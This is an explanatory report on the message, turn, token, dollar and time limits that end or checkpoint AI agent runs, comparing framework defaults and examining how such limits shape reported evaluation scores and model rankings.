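# When to checkpoint or stop an AI agent: message, token and time limits and the evidence for them

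## What does a limit count, and what happens when an agent reaches it?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. Software gives the model a task, carries out the actions it requests, such as running a command or opening a file, and returns the results, until the model signals that it has finished or something stops it. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first prompt to the end, also called a trajectory, rollout or sample in research papers. A run may not end by itself, because the model can get stuck on a task it has no realistic prospect of completing, or a single command can hang indefinitely. People who operate agents therefore set limits, which are fixed amounts of a resource, such as 300 calls to the model, two dollars or fifteen minutes, at which the software ends the run.

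"Threshold" is a broader term than "limit" and covers any value that triggers a stop, a save or a review, whether that value is a count or a score, such as an estimated risk of failure. The number in a limit means little without its unit, because different counts grow at different rates as a run gets longer. A run that doubles in length may use twice as much of one resource and four times as much of another.

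### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The agent first assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. This text is split into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. The model reads these as input tokens and writes new ones, called output tokens, which form either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the agent runs it, adds the output to the earlier prompt and sends the whole text to the model again, because Codex keeps each request self-contained.

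Anthropic's guide to its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the loop behind its coding product Claude Code, includes an example with four turns, where a turn is one call to the model that produces one reply. A user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. In the first turn, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. In the second, it opens two files. In the third, it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the fourth, it writes a short report to the user.

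A message is one entry in the conversation, whether from the user, the model or a tool. The four turns above contain five tool calls, so they usually add nine messages, four from the model and five from tools, to the user's request and any standing instructions. The count depends on the software, though. Anthropic's kit emits a separate message for each tool request, so the same session has six messages from the model.

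"Turn" is even more ambiguous. Bolin uses it for everything between a user's message and the agent's final answer, which can include hundreds of tool calls. *Task budgets*, a guide to a different Anthropic feature, also uses it in that broad sense. A limit of 50 turns could therefore mean 50 calls to the model or 50 exchanges with a person. Settings that cap turns generally count calls to the model, so "turn" means one such call in the rest of this report.

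### The available units

Inspect is the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes eight things an Inspect limit can count, and operators can add others.

| Limit on | What Inspect counts | When Inspect checks |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Every entry in the conversation, opening prompts included | Before each model call, and whenever the conversation changes |
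| Turns | Model calls; a retried call counts once | As it records each turn |
| All tokens | Input and output of every call, so resent history counts again | At each model call |
| Output tokens | Only what the model writes, including its reasoning | At each model call |
| Weighted tokens | A formula, such as a tenth of input plus all output | At each model call |
| Dollars | Tokens multiplied by prices that the operator supplies | At each model call |
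| Clock time | Elapsed time | Continuously; a timer cancels the run |
| Working time | Clock time minus time spent waiting | Periodically, for instance at model calls |

Unlike a turn limit, a message limit allows fewer turns to agents that make several tool calls per turn. Under UK AISI's example limit of 30 messages, an agent that starts with two opening prompts and makes one tool call per turn adds two messages a turn, so it reaches the limit after 14 turns. An agent that starts with the same prompts but makes five tool calls per turn adds six messages a turn and exceeds the limit in its fifth turn, though by then it has requested 25 tool calls, compared with the first agent's 14.

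The default token limit in Inspect counts all tokens, including history that the model has already read. An output-only limit excludes that history, so the count doesn't rise just because the conversation gets longer. A weighted limit is a compromise that counts different types of token at different rates. GitHub's *Effective Tokens Specification*, which covers agents that run automated jobs on its code-hosting service, counts ordinary input at 1.0, cached input at 0.1, and output and reasoning at 4.0. These weights roughly follow prices. *Effective Tokens replaced by AI Credits* (2026) later replaced the weighted unit with a spending unit, at 10,000 effective tokens to one credit, so an old limit of a million effective tokens became 100 credits.

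A dollar limit is only as accurate as the prices used to calculate spending. Inspect requires four prices for each model: input, output, cache writes and cache reads. If the operator has a second model monitoring the agent or approving its tool calls, Inspect reports that model's cost but does not count it toward the limit, so the reported cost of a run can exceed its dollar limit.

Clock time is the simplest unit, but it is the most affected by delays outside the agent. The software may have to wait for a busy provider before it can call the model, and an evaluator who launches hundreds of runs at once may create queues. Inspect calculates working time by subtracting time spent waiting for a connection, retrying a failed request, or waiting for a person to answer a question or approve a tool call. Inspect cannot observe everything an agent does inside its sandbox (the isolated environment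 in which it runs commands), so it can undercount, and a run can last much longer than its working limit. UK AISI advises always setting a clock limit as well, and its example pairs a 10-minute working limit with a 30-minute clock limit. It also gives each shell command a three-minute timeout so that one bad command cannot use up all the time allowed.

### At the limit

When an agent reaches a limit, Inspect ends the run early and scores whatever output exists, without treating the limit as an error. According to UK AISI, the score is nearly always "incorrect". UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* describes Inspect's standard loop, in which the agent finishes by calling a special submit tool. An agent cut off one turn before it would have submitted will usually get the same score as one that made no progress.

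That score hides the fact that the agent had not finished by the limit and the evaluator doesn't know whether it would have finished with a higher one. Such a run is called a censored run, a term from statistics for an observation that ends before the outcome occurs. If the run would have succeeded, stopping it was a false stop (papers also call this a false abort or false kill).

Other software handles the limit differently. When a run in Anthropic's kit reaches its turn cap, it returns an error label and no final answer, along with the cost, the number of turns and an identifier the operator can use to resume the session. The closing report to the user counts as a turn. On the test-fixing job, a cap of two would have stopped the agent before it edited anything, while a cap of three would have let it fix the tests but still labelled the run an error, because no turn remained for the report.

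Limits can also apply to part of a run. An agent may hand a subtask to another agent, called a subagent, that has its own limit. When a subagent that Inspect runs as a tool reaches its limit, the main agent receives a message that the limit was reached, and the run continues.

Most limits are checked between model calls, so runs tend to end a little past them. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), since October Inspect has refused to send a model call once usage has reached a token or dollar limit, but a call that starts just below the limit still runs to completion. Anthropic's kit calculates cost from the token count that arrives with each reply, so it can compare spending with the cap only after the reply arrives. Any subagents still running add to the excess before they stop. Time limits are the exception, because Inspect's timer cancels the run at the next point where the program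 can be interrupted, which may be in the middle of a tool call.

"Stop" and "checkpoint" can refer to ending a run, saving its state or pausing it for review. A state checkpoint is a saved copy of a run from which the software can resume after a crash. The agent keeps working after the save, and UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* explains that Inspect saves the copy between turns. A review checkpoint pauses a run until a person has looked at it. The same count can trigger any of the three actions. In UK AISI's guides, 500,000 tokens is both the example of a limit that ends a run and the default interval between saves.

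Some limits pause a run and keep its state, so the operator can decide later whether to continue. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates a dollar cap of this type on Anthropic's hosted agents. The agent was asked to research and write a market report using the web, with a deliberately low cap of $0.10. The session paused at $0.12, after 11 tool calls and before the agent had written any of the report, with its files and conversation intact. Avilla raised the cap to $5.00, and the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished at a total cost of $1.83. If the cap had ended the run, the $0.12 would have been wasted, and an evaluator would have recorded a failure on a task that the agent could do.

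### Why the units disagree

Take a run in which the opening prompt is 2,000 tokens long and each turn adds another 2,000, of which the model writes 500 and a tool returns 1,500. Because the software resends the whole history, the model reads 2,000 tokens in the first turn, 4,000 in the second and 100,000 in the fiftieth. Over n turns the total is

2,000 × n(n + 1) / 2

which comes to 2.55 million input tokens for 50 turns and 10.1 million for 100. Twice the turns means roughly four times the tokens, while the number of messages only doubles.

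Suppose the operator sets a limit of 5 million input tokens. The run has read 4.97 million after 70 turns and 5.11 million after 71, so it ends at the 71st. If the limit also counted output tokens, the run would end one turn earlier. Doubling the limit to 10 million allows only about 40% more turns, with the run ending at the 100th. The same limit can also allow quite different numbers of turns depending on how much text the tools return. If each turn added twice as much text (4,000 tokens) and the opening prompt were also twice as long, the 5-million limit would end the run at the 50th turn.

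Bolin concedes that the amount of text Codex sends grows quadratically, and the remedy is caching. When a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for every token, and the results for one token depend only on the tokens before it. If a new prompt begins with exactly the text of the previous one, the provider can reuse the stored results and compute only the new part. An agent's conversation normally grows by additions at the end, so caching suits it almost perfectly. But changing the tools, the model or the working folder during a run can break the match and lose the cache. Codex once lost the cache just because a bug made it list its tools in an inconsistent order.

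Providers charge much less for cached input. UK AISI's example price file puts Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2.00 per million tokens of ordinary input, $2.50 for input that the provider also writes to the cache, $0.10 for input it reads from the cache, and $10.00 for output. At those prices, with perfect caching, and with one tool call per turn and two opening prompts, the example run looks like this:

| Unit | After 50 turns | After 100 turns | Growth |
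|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 102 | 202 | 2.0 times |
| Output tokens | 25,000 | 50,000 | 2.0 times |
| Input tokens | 2.55 million | 10.1 million | 4.0 times |
| A tenth of input plus all output | 280,000 | 1.06 million | 3.8 times |
| GitHub's weighted tokens | 445,000 | 1.39 million | 3.1 times |
| Dollars, with caching | $0.75 | $1.99 | 2.7 times |
| Dollars, without caching | $5.35 | $20.70 | 3.9 times |

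Caching slows the growth in cost, but cost still rises faster than the number of turns. Each rereading is cheap, but the rereadings accumulate, and by the 100th turn they account for half the bill. The last two rows differ by a factor of about seven at 50 turns and ten at 100, so an operator who converts a token count into money at list prices will set a dollar limit far looser than intended.

Anthropic's task budgets count each token once, when it first appears. In the company's three-call example, the agent generates 15,000 tokens and receives 4,000 from tools, so the budget falls by 19,000. A limit on all input and output tokens would have counted about 36,000, because the three calls carried nearly 21,000 tokens of input in total, much of it repeated. The model sees a countdown and can use it to wrap up in time, but the budget is advisory, and reaching zero does not end the run. Anthropic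 warns that the model may overshoot if it is in the middle of something that would be worse to interrupt than to finish.

### Turns and cost in real runs

Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, recalculated what 600 published coding-agent runs would have cost under caching, using 150 runs for each combination of two open-weight models and two agent programs. The runs were long, with medians between 60 and 134 turns depending on the combination. The tool outputs were short, with a median between 118 and 286 tokens, well under the 1,500 in the invented example above. The huge log files that engineers worry about made up roughly the top 1% of outputs.

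Turn count alone explained 84% of the variation in cost between runs, with cost on a logarithmic scale. The average size of tool outputs explained 4%. Cost rose as turn count to the power 1.23, so a run with twice the turns cost about 2.3 times as much. The median cost was seven times higher in the tenth of runs with the most turns than in the tenth with the fewest, even though the median tool output was smaller, at 334 tokens compared with 655.

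Kumar also priced the same runs as if there were no caching, as several earlier studies had done, and the result was on average 7.1 times too high. This factor grew with the length of the run, from 5.3 for runs under 40 turns to 8.0 for runs above 130. These figures are for almost perfect caching, with about 98.6% of input tokens coming from the cache. At 90% of that efficiency the result is 4.0 times too high, and at 50% it is 1.45 times too high.

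These figures support a turn limit as a rough control on spending, with reservations. Kumar points out that part of the 84% is arithmetic, because a run's cost is the sum of its turns' costs and more turns nearly always cost more. The more informative findings are the exponent above one and the smaller outputs in longer runs, which do not follow from that definition. A bigger problem for anyone setting a limit is that the collection leaves out runs that reached their maximum number of turns or that the software ended early, even where the agent's fix worked. The study therefore covers only runs that no limit cut short. Kumar also did not test whether agents could do the same work in fewer turns.

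### Compaction

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, and long runs fill it. To let the agent continue, the software usually compacts the conversation by replacing older history with a summary or removing parts of it. By default, Inspect does this when the input reaches 90% of the window, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. Codex and Claude Code also compact automatically.

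Compaction reduces the number of input tokens a long run reads by replacing earlier history with a summary. With a window of 200,000 tokens, the example run would compact at about its 90th turn. If the summary and the opening prompt together came to 10,000 tokens, the run would have read about 8.4 million input tokens by its 100th turn, rather than the 10.1 million given by the plain formula. Part of the cost saving is lost immediately, because the shortened history no longer matches the cached text and the model has to read the summary afresh. Anthropic also says that the summary may not preserve specific instructions from early in the conversation.

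The effect can be worse for a message count, because the count may fall. If the software deletes old messages when the window fills, a run can stay below its message limit indefinitely. UK AISI warns of this with Inspect's truncation option, which drops old messages from the conversation itself, and suggests a time or token limit instead. Inspect's compaction is safer because it shortens only what the model reads and keeps the full history, so the message count keeps rising. Neither option lowers a turn count, and Inspect does not count the call that writes the summary as a turn. Task budgets have a similar problem when an operator's own code rewrites the history, because the countdown returns to its full amount unless that code passes on how much of the budget remains. When Anthropic's servers do the compacting, the tokens already used still count.

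## Where do the limits in use come from?

Agent software comes with default limits, so operators often haven't chosen the limit that ends a run. LangGraph, from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, lets a developer lay out an agent's work as a graph of connected steps. OpenAI's *Running agents* covers OpenAI's kit, the Agents SDK, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* covers the kit from the test-fixing example. PraisonAI is a smaller framework. *Budget* describes the spending controls in an agent from Docker, a company that makes software for packaging and running programs.

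| Software | What the limit counts | Default | Purpose given |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain's LangGraph | Super-steps (rounds of the graph) | 10,007 in Python, 25 in JavaScript | Preventing infinite loops |
| OpenAI's Agents SDK | Turns | 10 | "Safety limit" |
| PraisonAI | Rounds of tool calls | 10 | Preventing runaway agents |
| Anthropic's Agent SDK | Turns or dollars | No limit | Containing open-ended tasks |
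| Docker's agent | Dollars, tokens or time | No limit | Capping what a run may spend |

These purposes explain why a limit exists, but not why it has a particular size. Any finite limit eventually stops an endless loop, so preventing loops justifies a limit of 10,007 steps as much as one of 25. The table does not include worse behaviour in long conversations, which was Microsoft's reason for limiting Bing chats in 2023.

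The meaning of a setting can also change while the number stays the same. In its September 2026 guide, Anthropic described its turn cap as counting only turns in which the agent uses tools. By November, Anthropic was also counting the final reply, so a cap of three was no longer enough for the test-fixing job.

### Protection against endless loops

A super-step in LangGraph is one round in which the graph runs every step that is ready, in parallel if there are several. In the simplest agent, the model call takes one super-step and the tool calls take the next, so a limit of 25 super-steps allows 13 model calls. The unit is easy to misread. In the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi asked whether the number referred to super-steps, model calls or something else, and another user worked out from the source code that it was super-steps. nirgi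 wanted to stop the agent just before the limit because the software did not seem to return partial work after reaching it.

The Python default used to be 25 too. *Best practices for parallel nodes (fanouts)*, another forum thread, quotes the line of source code that set it, and LangChain's *recursion_limit* gives the same default for the company's core library. LangGraph's Python default was 10,000 from version 1.0.6 and has been 10,007 since version 1.1.4, while LangChain's JavaScript guide still gives 25. An agent stuck in a loop would therefore take about 400 times as many steps in Python as in JavaScript before the software stopped it.

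The extra seven steps in LangGraph's default limit of 10,007 probably have nothing to do with agents. The release notes in *pypi langgraph 1.1.4* list a fix to "avoid recursion limit default sentinel collision". A sentinel is a value that software treats as a special signal, in this case probably that nobody has set a limit. If 10,000 was both the default and the sentinel, LangGraph could not distinguish an operator who had set the limit to 10,000 from one who had set no limit. A default of 10,007 makes that confusion unlikely because hardly anyone would choose that number.

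LangChain also uses 25 as a minimum. According to *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*, LangChain's coding agent rejects any lower setting because it "would break otherwise-valid runs". LangChain says in *GraphRecursionError* that the limit is meant to prevent infinite loops, but acknowledges in its troubleshooting advice that complex graphs "may hit the default limit naturally", and its example raises the limit to 1,000. Reaching the limit therefore doesn't show whether a run was stuck in a loop or just long, so someone has to look at the run to find out.

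PraisonAI comes closest to justifying a particular number. It advises that "5-10 iterations handles most tasks" and that higher values risk infinite loops. The 5-10 figure could be true of simple questions that need a search or two, but PraisonAI gives no data with it, and it is clearly false of some common work, since at least half of the coding runs that Kumar priced took 60 turns or more. The warning about infinite loops is wrong if taken literally, because a higher cap only lets a loop run for longer.

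OpenAI's default of 10 is low by the same comparison. OpenAI also counts each call to the model as a turn, so the default would cover the four-turn test-fixing job but not a typical run in Kumar's collection. An operator can raise the limit. The Python edition of OpenAI's *Running agents* shows how to return a prepared reply instead of an error when a run reaches the limit. In its example, the reply asks the user to narrow the request.

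### Cost control

Anthropic sets no default limit and leaves the decision to the developer. It considers letting the model run until it finishes fine for a well-defined task, but warns that a prompt such as "improve this codebase" can take a long time. It recommends a budget as a good default for agents in production. Avilla also recommends one for Anthropic's hosted agents, because an unattended agent might retry an unreliable test all night and the operator wouldn't find out until the bill arrived. On that service, a budget can't be added to a session that started without one, or restored once removed.

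Unlike protection against loops, cost control can give a specific limit. An evaluator with $2,000 for 1,000 runs can spend an average of $2 on each. That figure depends on the evaluator's funds, not on how much work the task needs, so a cap set this way may be far too low for a hard task and needlessly high for an easy one.

One limit often serves several purposes. LangChain offers an optional cap on model calls, separate from LangGraph's step limit, and lists its uses as controlling cost, keeping test runs short, stopping loops and enforcing an organisation's usage rules. These uses call for different values. A developer checking that an agent starts properly may want a cap of three calls, while a cap meant only to catch loops could be in the hundreds.

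### Example values in documentation

Documentation also includes example limits that are not defaults. LangChain's example for its model-call cap allows 3 calls per run and 10 per conversation, and Docker's sample budget is 50 cents, 100,000 tokens and 10 minutes. Neither company presents these limits as suitable for real work.

The Inspect guide from UK AISI describes its timeouts, 15 minutes for the run and three minutes for each command, "as examples only rather than recommend values", because the right timeout depends on the task. The guide's other example limits are 30 messages, 500K tokens (512,000 in the code), 300 turns and $2. UK AISI applies all of them to the same sample task, a set of hacking puzzles called InterCode CTF.

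These examples are not equivalent. In the invented run from the previous section, each turn makes one tool call and adds 2,000 tokens. We assume no compaction here.

| Inspect's example limit | Where it would end the invented run |
|---|---|
| 30 messages | After turn 14 |
| 500K tokens | At turn 22 |
| $2, with caching, at the example prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | At turn 101 |
| 300 turns | At turn 300 |

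An operator who copied the first value would give the agent about a twentieth of the turns the last one allows. UK AISI chose the values to show how each setting works, so the mismatch is not an error. But a reader would learn very little about the limit used from an evaluation report that cited "Inspect's example limit".

### Comparability

A limit can also keep comparisons fair. Bernstein, a small tool that launches command-line agents, normally calculates a turn limit from the complexity of the task, the model and the timeout. It also lets users set a fixed limit, partly because a benchmark may need the same reproducible turn limit for every model. Any number would meet that need if everyone used it, but the choice still affects the results because a low limit favours agents that do more in each turn.

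In *Better, Faster, Stronger*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set one of their caps high enough that it would rarely cut a run short. They compared several ways for an agent to learn from experience, including their own system, SpeedRunner, which reviews earlier runs and writes short programs, called skills, that the agent can reuse. One of their tests was Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources and makes tools. The game ends when the character dies or has taken 2,000 actions. They also capped model calls at 2,000, to avoid disadvantaging the methods that write code by cutting them off early. They report that runs rarely exceeded this cap.

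The researchers also limited every run in the study to 30 minutes of clock time, to protect against loops inside the programs the agents had written. A cap on model calls would not stop such a loop, because the program can repeat forever within a single call. When time ran out, the researchers scored the run on the current state of the game and counted its tokens and partial progress in the results.

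### Observed plateaus

Huang and colleagues based the caps for their other two tests on what they had observed. They allowed 30 model calls in BabyAI, a simulated grid where the agent follows instructions, in this case to pick up one object and then go to another. They allowed 100 in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of primary-school science, from which they used tasks on electricity and classification. The agents could make only one tool call per reply, so these caps also limited tool calls. They explain that in both tests additional tool calls no longer meaningfully improved the success rate, so a larger budget would have raised costs without changing the main results.

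This is a better reason than the others because it ties the limit to what the agent achieves. But the same sentence is given for both tests, without success rates at other caps, so a reader cannot tell whether success levelled off at 15 calls or at 29, or how small a gain had to be to count as not meaningful.

A plateau also depends on the agent. With GPT-5.4-mini, a plain agent that could only make individual moves solved about 67% of the BabyAI tasks. With SpeedRunner's skills, the same model solved nearly all of them while writing roughly an eighth as many tokens. One call to a skill can carry out a sequence of moves, so 30 calls allow far more activity with the skills than without them. A cap that suits one method could be too low or wastefully high for another, even with the same model and tasks.

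### Published data behind the numbers

The SWE-agent paper (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail about its cap. SWE-agent was an early coding agent, and its developers tested it on SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. Each run had a budget of $4. If that ran out, the software submitted whatever edits the agent had made so far.

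Successful runs with GPT-4 had a median cost of $1.21 and a median length of 12 steps, while unsuccessful runs had a mean of $2.52 and 21 steps. Comparing medians with means may exaggerate the gap, because a few expensive runs raise a mean more than a median. The developers also found that 93% of the solved tasks ended before the budget ran out, compared with 69% of all tasks. They concluded that a larger budget was unlikely to improve performance much.

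Those two percentages imply that runs that finished within the budget succeeded about six times as often as runs that exhausted it, which supports the conclusion only indirectly. The 31% of runs that reached the cap were cut off before they finished, and their low success rate partly reflects the software submitting unfinished work. To find out how much a larger budget would have helped, the developers would have had to let some of those runs continue. Their conclusion was a reasonable guess about the agents of 2024, but later models have made good use of much larger budgets.

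Nine of the limits described here are used by software or researchers: LangGraph's two defaults, those of OpenAI and PraisonAI, the four caps in Huang and colleagues' study, and SWE-agent's $4. Only SWE-agent's cap has published figures to support it, and they all come from runs under that cap. Four others, PraisonAI's 10 and the caps for BabyAI, ScienceWorld and Crafter, are justified only by a remark about how much agents need or use. The remaining four are justified only by a general purpose. Nine limits are too few to show how the field sets them, and companies such as OpenAI may have unpublished usage data.

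## How does a limit change the score an evaluation reports?

When an evaluator stops runs at a limit, the score is the share of tasks the agent solved within that limit. Readers often take it as a measure of what the agent could do without a limit. The difference can be tiny or very large, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

### The success curve

A success curve shows how the score depends on the limit. For a budget b,

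S(b) = (runs that reach a correct answer using at most b) ÷ (all runs)

and a reported score is one point on that curve.

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 100 tasks, with one run each and a limit of 2 million tokens. The agent solves 40 tasks, gives wrong answers to 30, and is still working on the other 30 when it reaches the limit. The score is 40%. The last 30 runs are censored, and any number of them might have succeeded without the limit, so the score could have been from 40% to 70%. In general, the score without the limit is at least the reported score, and at most the reported score plus the share of runs that the limit stopped.

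Leaving out the stopped runs would give 40 out of 70, or 57%. A score calculated this way is usually too high, because the tasks an agent finishes tend to be easier for it.

In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave six models 30 school arithmetic problems each, with a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results. One model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, solved 20 problems and reached the step limit on the other 10. Its score would normally be reported as 67%, but it gave no wrong answers, so the bounds run from 67% to 100%. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), a study of agents on four research tasks, 19.3% of runs used up their budget before producing a result. The same configuration often finished on some attempts and not on others, so it was partly a matter of chance which runs were cut off.

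Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with censored observations, is a better way to treat runs stopped by a limit than scoring them as failures. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) uses it to estimate how many interactions an agent needs for a task. A run stopped after 50 interactions then counts as evidence that the task needs more than 50.

An evaluator can calculate the score at a lower limit without new runs. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, did so in a joint test by government AI institutes from several countries. For each hypothetical limit, they counted a run as a success only if it had succeeded using no more tokens than the limit. The method cannot show what would happen at a higher limit. It also assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a lower one, which may be false if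 the agent knows its budget. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, points out in a July 2026 note that people plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, though it is unclear how large this effect is in agents.

### Gains from larger limits

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests with much larger limits than usual. UK AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a cybersecurity task, and Irregular, an AI security company, allowed 1,000 turns on its own tasks. Both tested models released before and during November 2025.

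Success rates kept rising as the limits grew, and rose more for the newer models. Agents solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. This is a rough estimate of how often late successes happen, because 8% of the 71 tasks in a later version of the task set would be only about six. UK AISI also warns that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely.

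Each doubling of the token limit raised the score by roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens therefore helped about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but added 25 times as many tokens to the limit. Runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

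UK AISI says that extra budget rarely changed results until the models of November 2025, which fits what SWE-agent's developers concluded in 2024.

A UK AISI team (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) then looked beyond cybersecurity in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of tasks. Each model attempted each task ten times. In half of these runs, the agent was told whether each answer it submitted was correct. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the software ended a run if the agent kept giving the same one.

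The table compares the highest limit in common use with the limit in the study. Gains are averages over the six models, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which uses its own point scale. The last column shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold steps between the two limits.

| Tasks | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
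| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | About 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | About 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line jobs) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | About 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real code) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | About 1 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | About 0.1 |

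McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software sets, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, have little room for improvement beyond the usual limits. This is convincing for SWE-Bench Pro but less so for TerminalBench, where the limit rose by only 37% and, judging by the last column, scores were still climbing almost as fast as on FrontierMath. TerminalBench's "usual" limit of 7.3 million tokens is also generous, since it corresponds to 3.3 hours, the longest time limit for any of its tasks, while the median is 15 minutes.

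Even with a limit of 10 million tokens, some TerminalBench runs were cut off before their outcome was known. Among the runs with feedback, 65.8% succeeded, 13.2% used up their tokens and 21.0% were stopped because the agent was repeating itself. Without the token limit, the success rate would have been between 66% and 79%, depending on how many of the runs that ran out of tokens would have gone on to succeed. If the runs stopped for repetition are also treated as cut off, the upper bound is 100%.

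The study's curve also cannot fall, because a run counts as a success from the moment the agent submits a correct answer, even if it later replaces that answer with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, success rates dropped on most of the sets, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this work, gives a larger figure for software. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The summary does not specify whether this is a relative increase or 25 percentage points. It is probably relative, because the same sentence gives about 22% for mathematics and academic tasks, where the paper found gains of only about 12 points over ranges of token limits at least as wide.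 On FrontierMath, the average success rate rose from about 51% to 62.5%, a relative increase of 23%. If the software figure is also relative, a final success rate of about 66% implies that agents solved about 53% of the tasks with 1 million tokens. The gain would then be about 13 points, roughly half the 25 points a reader might assume.

### Newer models and longer tasks

UK AISI also states in its summary that newer models gain more from larger budgets. The paper supports this for three of the six sets it analysed: FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the 71 cybersecurity tasks. On the other three, a model's release date had little to do with how much it gained from each tenfold increase in budget. These comparisons used ten models for the cybersecurity tasks and six for the other sets. Within a set, newer models also do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10-30% of tasks.

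The token limit has a large effect on UK AISI's estimates of time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models on cybersecurity tasks, the estimate is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend is about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The limit therefore affects how fast the field appears to be advancing, as well as how capable any one model appears. The 14-hour estimate is less certain. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, so 14 hours would be an extrapolation.

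A fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first because longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, UK AISI compared the time a person takes with the fewest tokens used in a successful run. Token use rose in proportion to human time raised to a power between roughly 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Tasks varied considerably around this trend, and the data could include only tasks that some agent had solved.

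### Cases where larger limits did not help

All six models' scores on HealthBench levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. According to UK AISI, this is because extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and help little when feedback is weak or absent. McFadyen and colleagues' runs with and without correctness feedback only partly support this. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the limit added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. On HealthBench, it added only 0.5 points with feedback and 0.1 without, so a lack of feedback cannot fully explain why scores there levelled off.

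The joint test shows that raising a limit may barely change the score even when most failed runs were censored. Seah and colleagues ran two unnamed open-weight models on two sets of security puzzles, with ten runs per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. On the harder set, Cybench, Model E solved about 10% of the tasks and reached the limit in about 81% of its failed runs. Its success rate without the limit could therefore have been anywhere from about 10%, if none of those censored runs would have succeeded, to about 83%, if all of them would have. When the researchers doubled the limit to 5 million tokens, the success rate barely changed. Model E was often repeating the same reasoning, and both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens.

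The bounds show what a limit leaves unknown, but not which outcome is likely. Model E and the newest models in UK AISI's tests could have the same score and the same number of censored runs, and only longer runs would show the difference between them.

Allowing more tokens might even make results worse. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) asked four open-weight models mathematics and science questions with caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens. These were single answers, not agent runs. Depending on the model and the question set, 3-19% of questions went from right to wrong at a higher cap, even when they excluded answers cut off by the cap. They attribute these reversals to overthinking.

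That explanation is doubtful because they used settings meant to make each model produce the same output every time. With those settings, an answer that a model completes within 512 tokens should be identical with a cap of 1,024, unless the model is told about the cap. Some of the reversals may be noise, because such settings do not guarantee identical output in practice. When Adeniji and colleagues repeated identical runs with the same kind of setting, one model's answers changed between correct and incorrect on 8% of questions.

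### Changes in ranking

The ranking of two models can reverse as the limit rises. On a set of school mathematics problems, Guedes de Souza and Panisson found that LLaMA-3.3 70B scored 62.4% and GPT-OSS 20B scored 48.6% with a cap of 256 tokens. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B had the highest score of all the models, 94.9%.

Some of these changes happen because models run out of tokens. On harder mathematics problems with the highest cap, GPT-OSS 20B had the best overall score, but Qwen-3 32B did best on the questions that all four models finished. Someone who pays for every token might reasonably prefer GPT-OSS, but finding out which model is better at mathematics would require a higher cap.

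The same thing happened with agents in the joint test. On the easier set of puzzles, Model F's success rate rose faster than Model E's and passed 50% within 125,000 tokens. At the full limit of 2.5 million tokens, Model E had the higher success rate, at about 68% compared with Model F's 57%.

Leaderboard costs may not help a buyer choose between agents, because they can be calculated inconsistently. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), a study of how to choose a coding agent on a budget, found that published costs differed from standardised estimates by a factor of up to 11.7.

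### Limits set at a plateau

One solution is to raise the limit until the score stops improving. METR did this in its 2025 work on time horizons, giving models enough tokens for their success rates to level off. Once a score has leveled off, it depends little on the exact limit, so different evaluators should get similar results.

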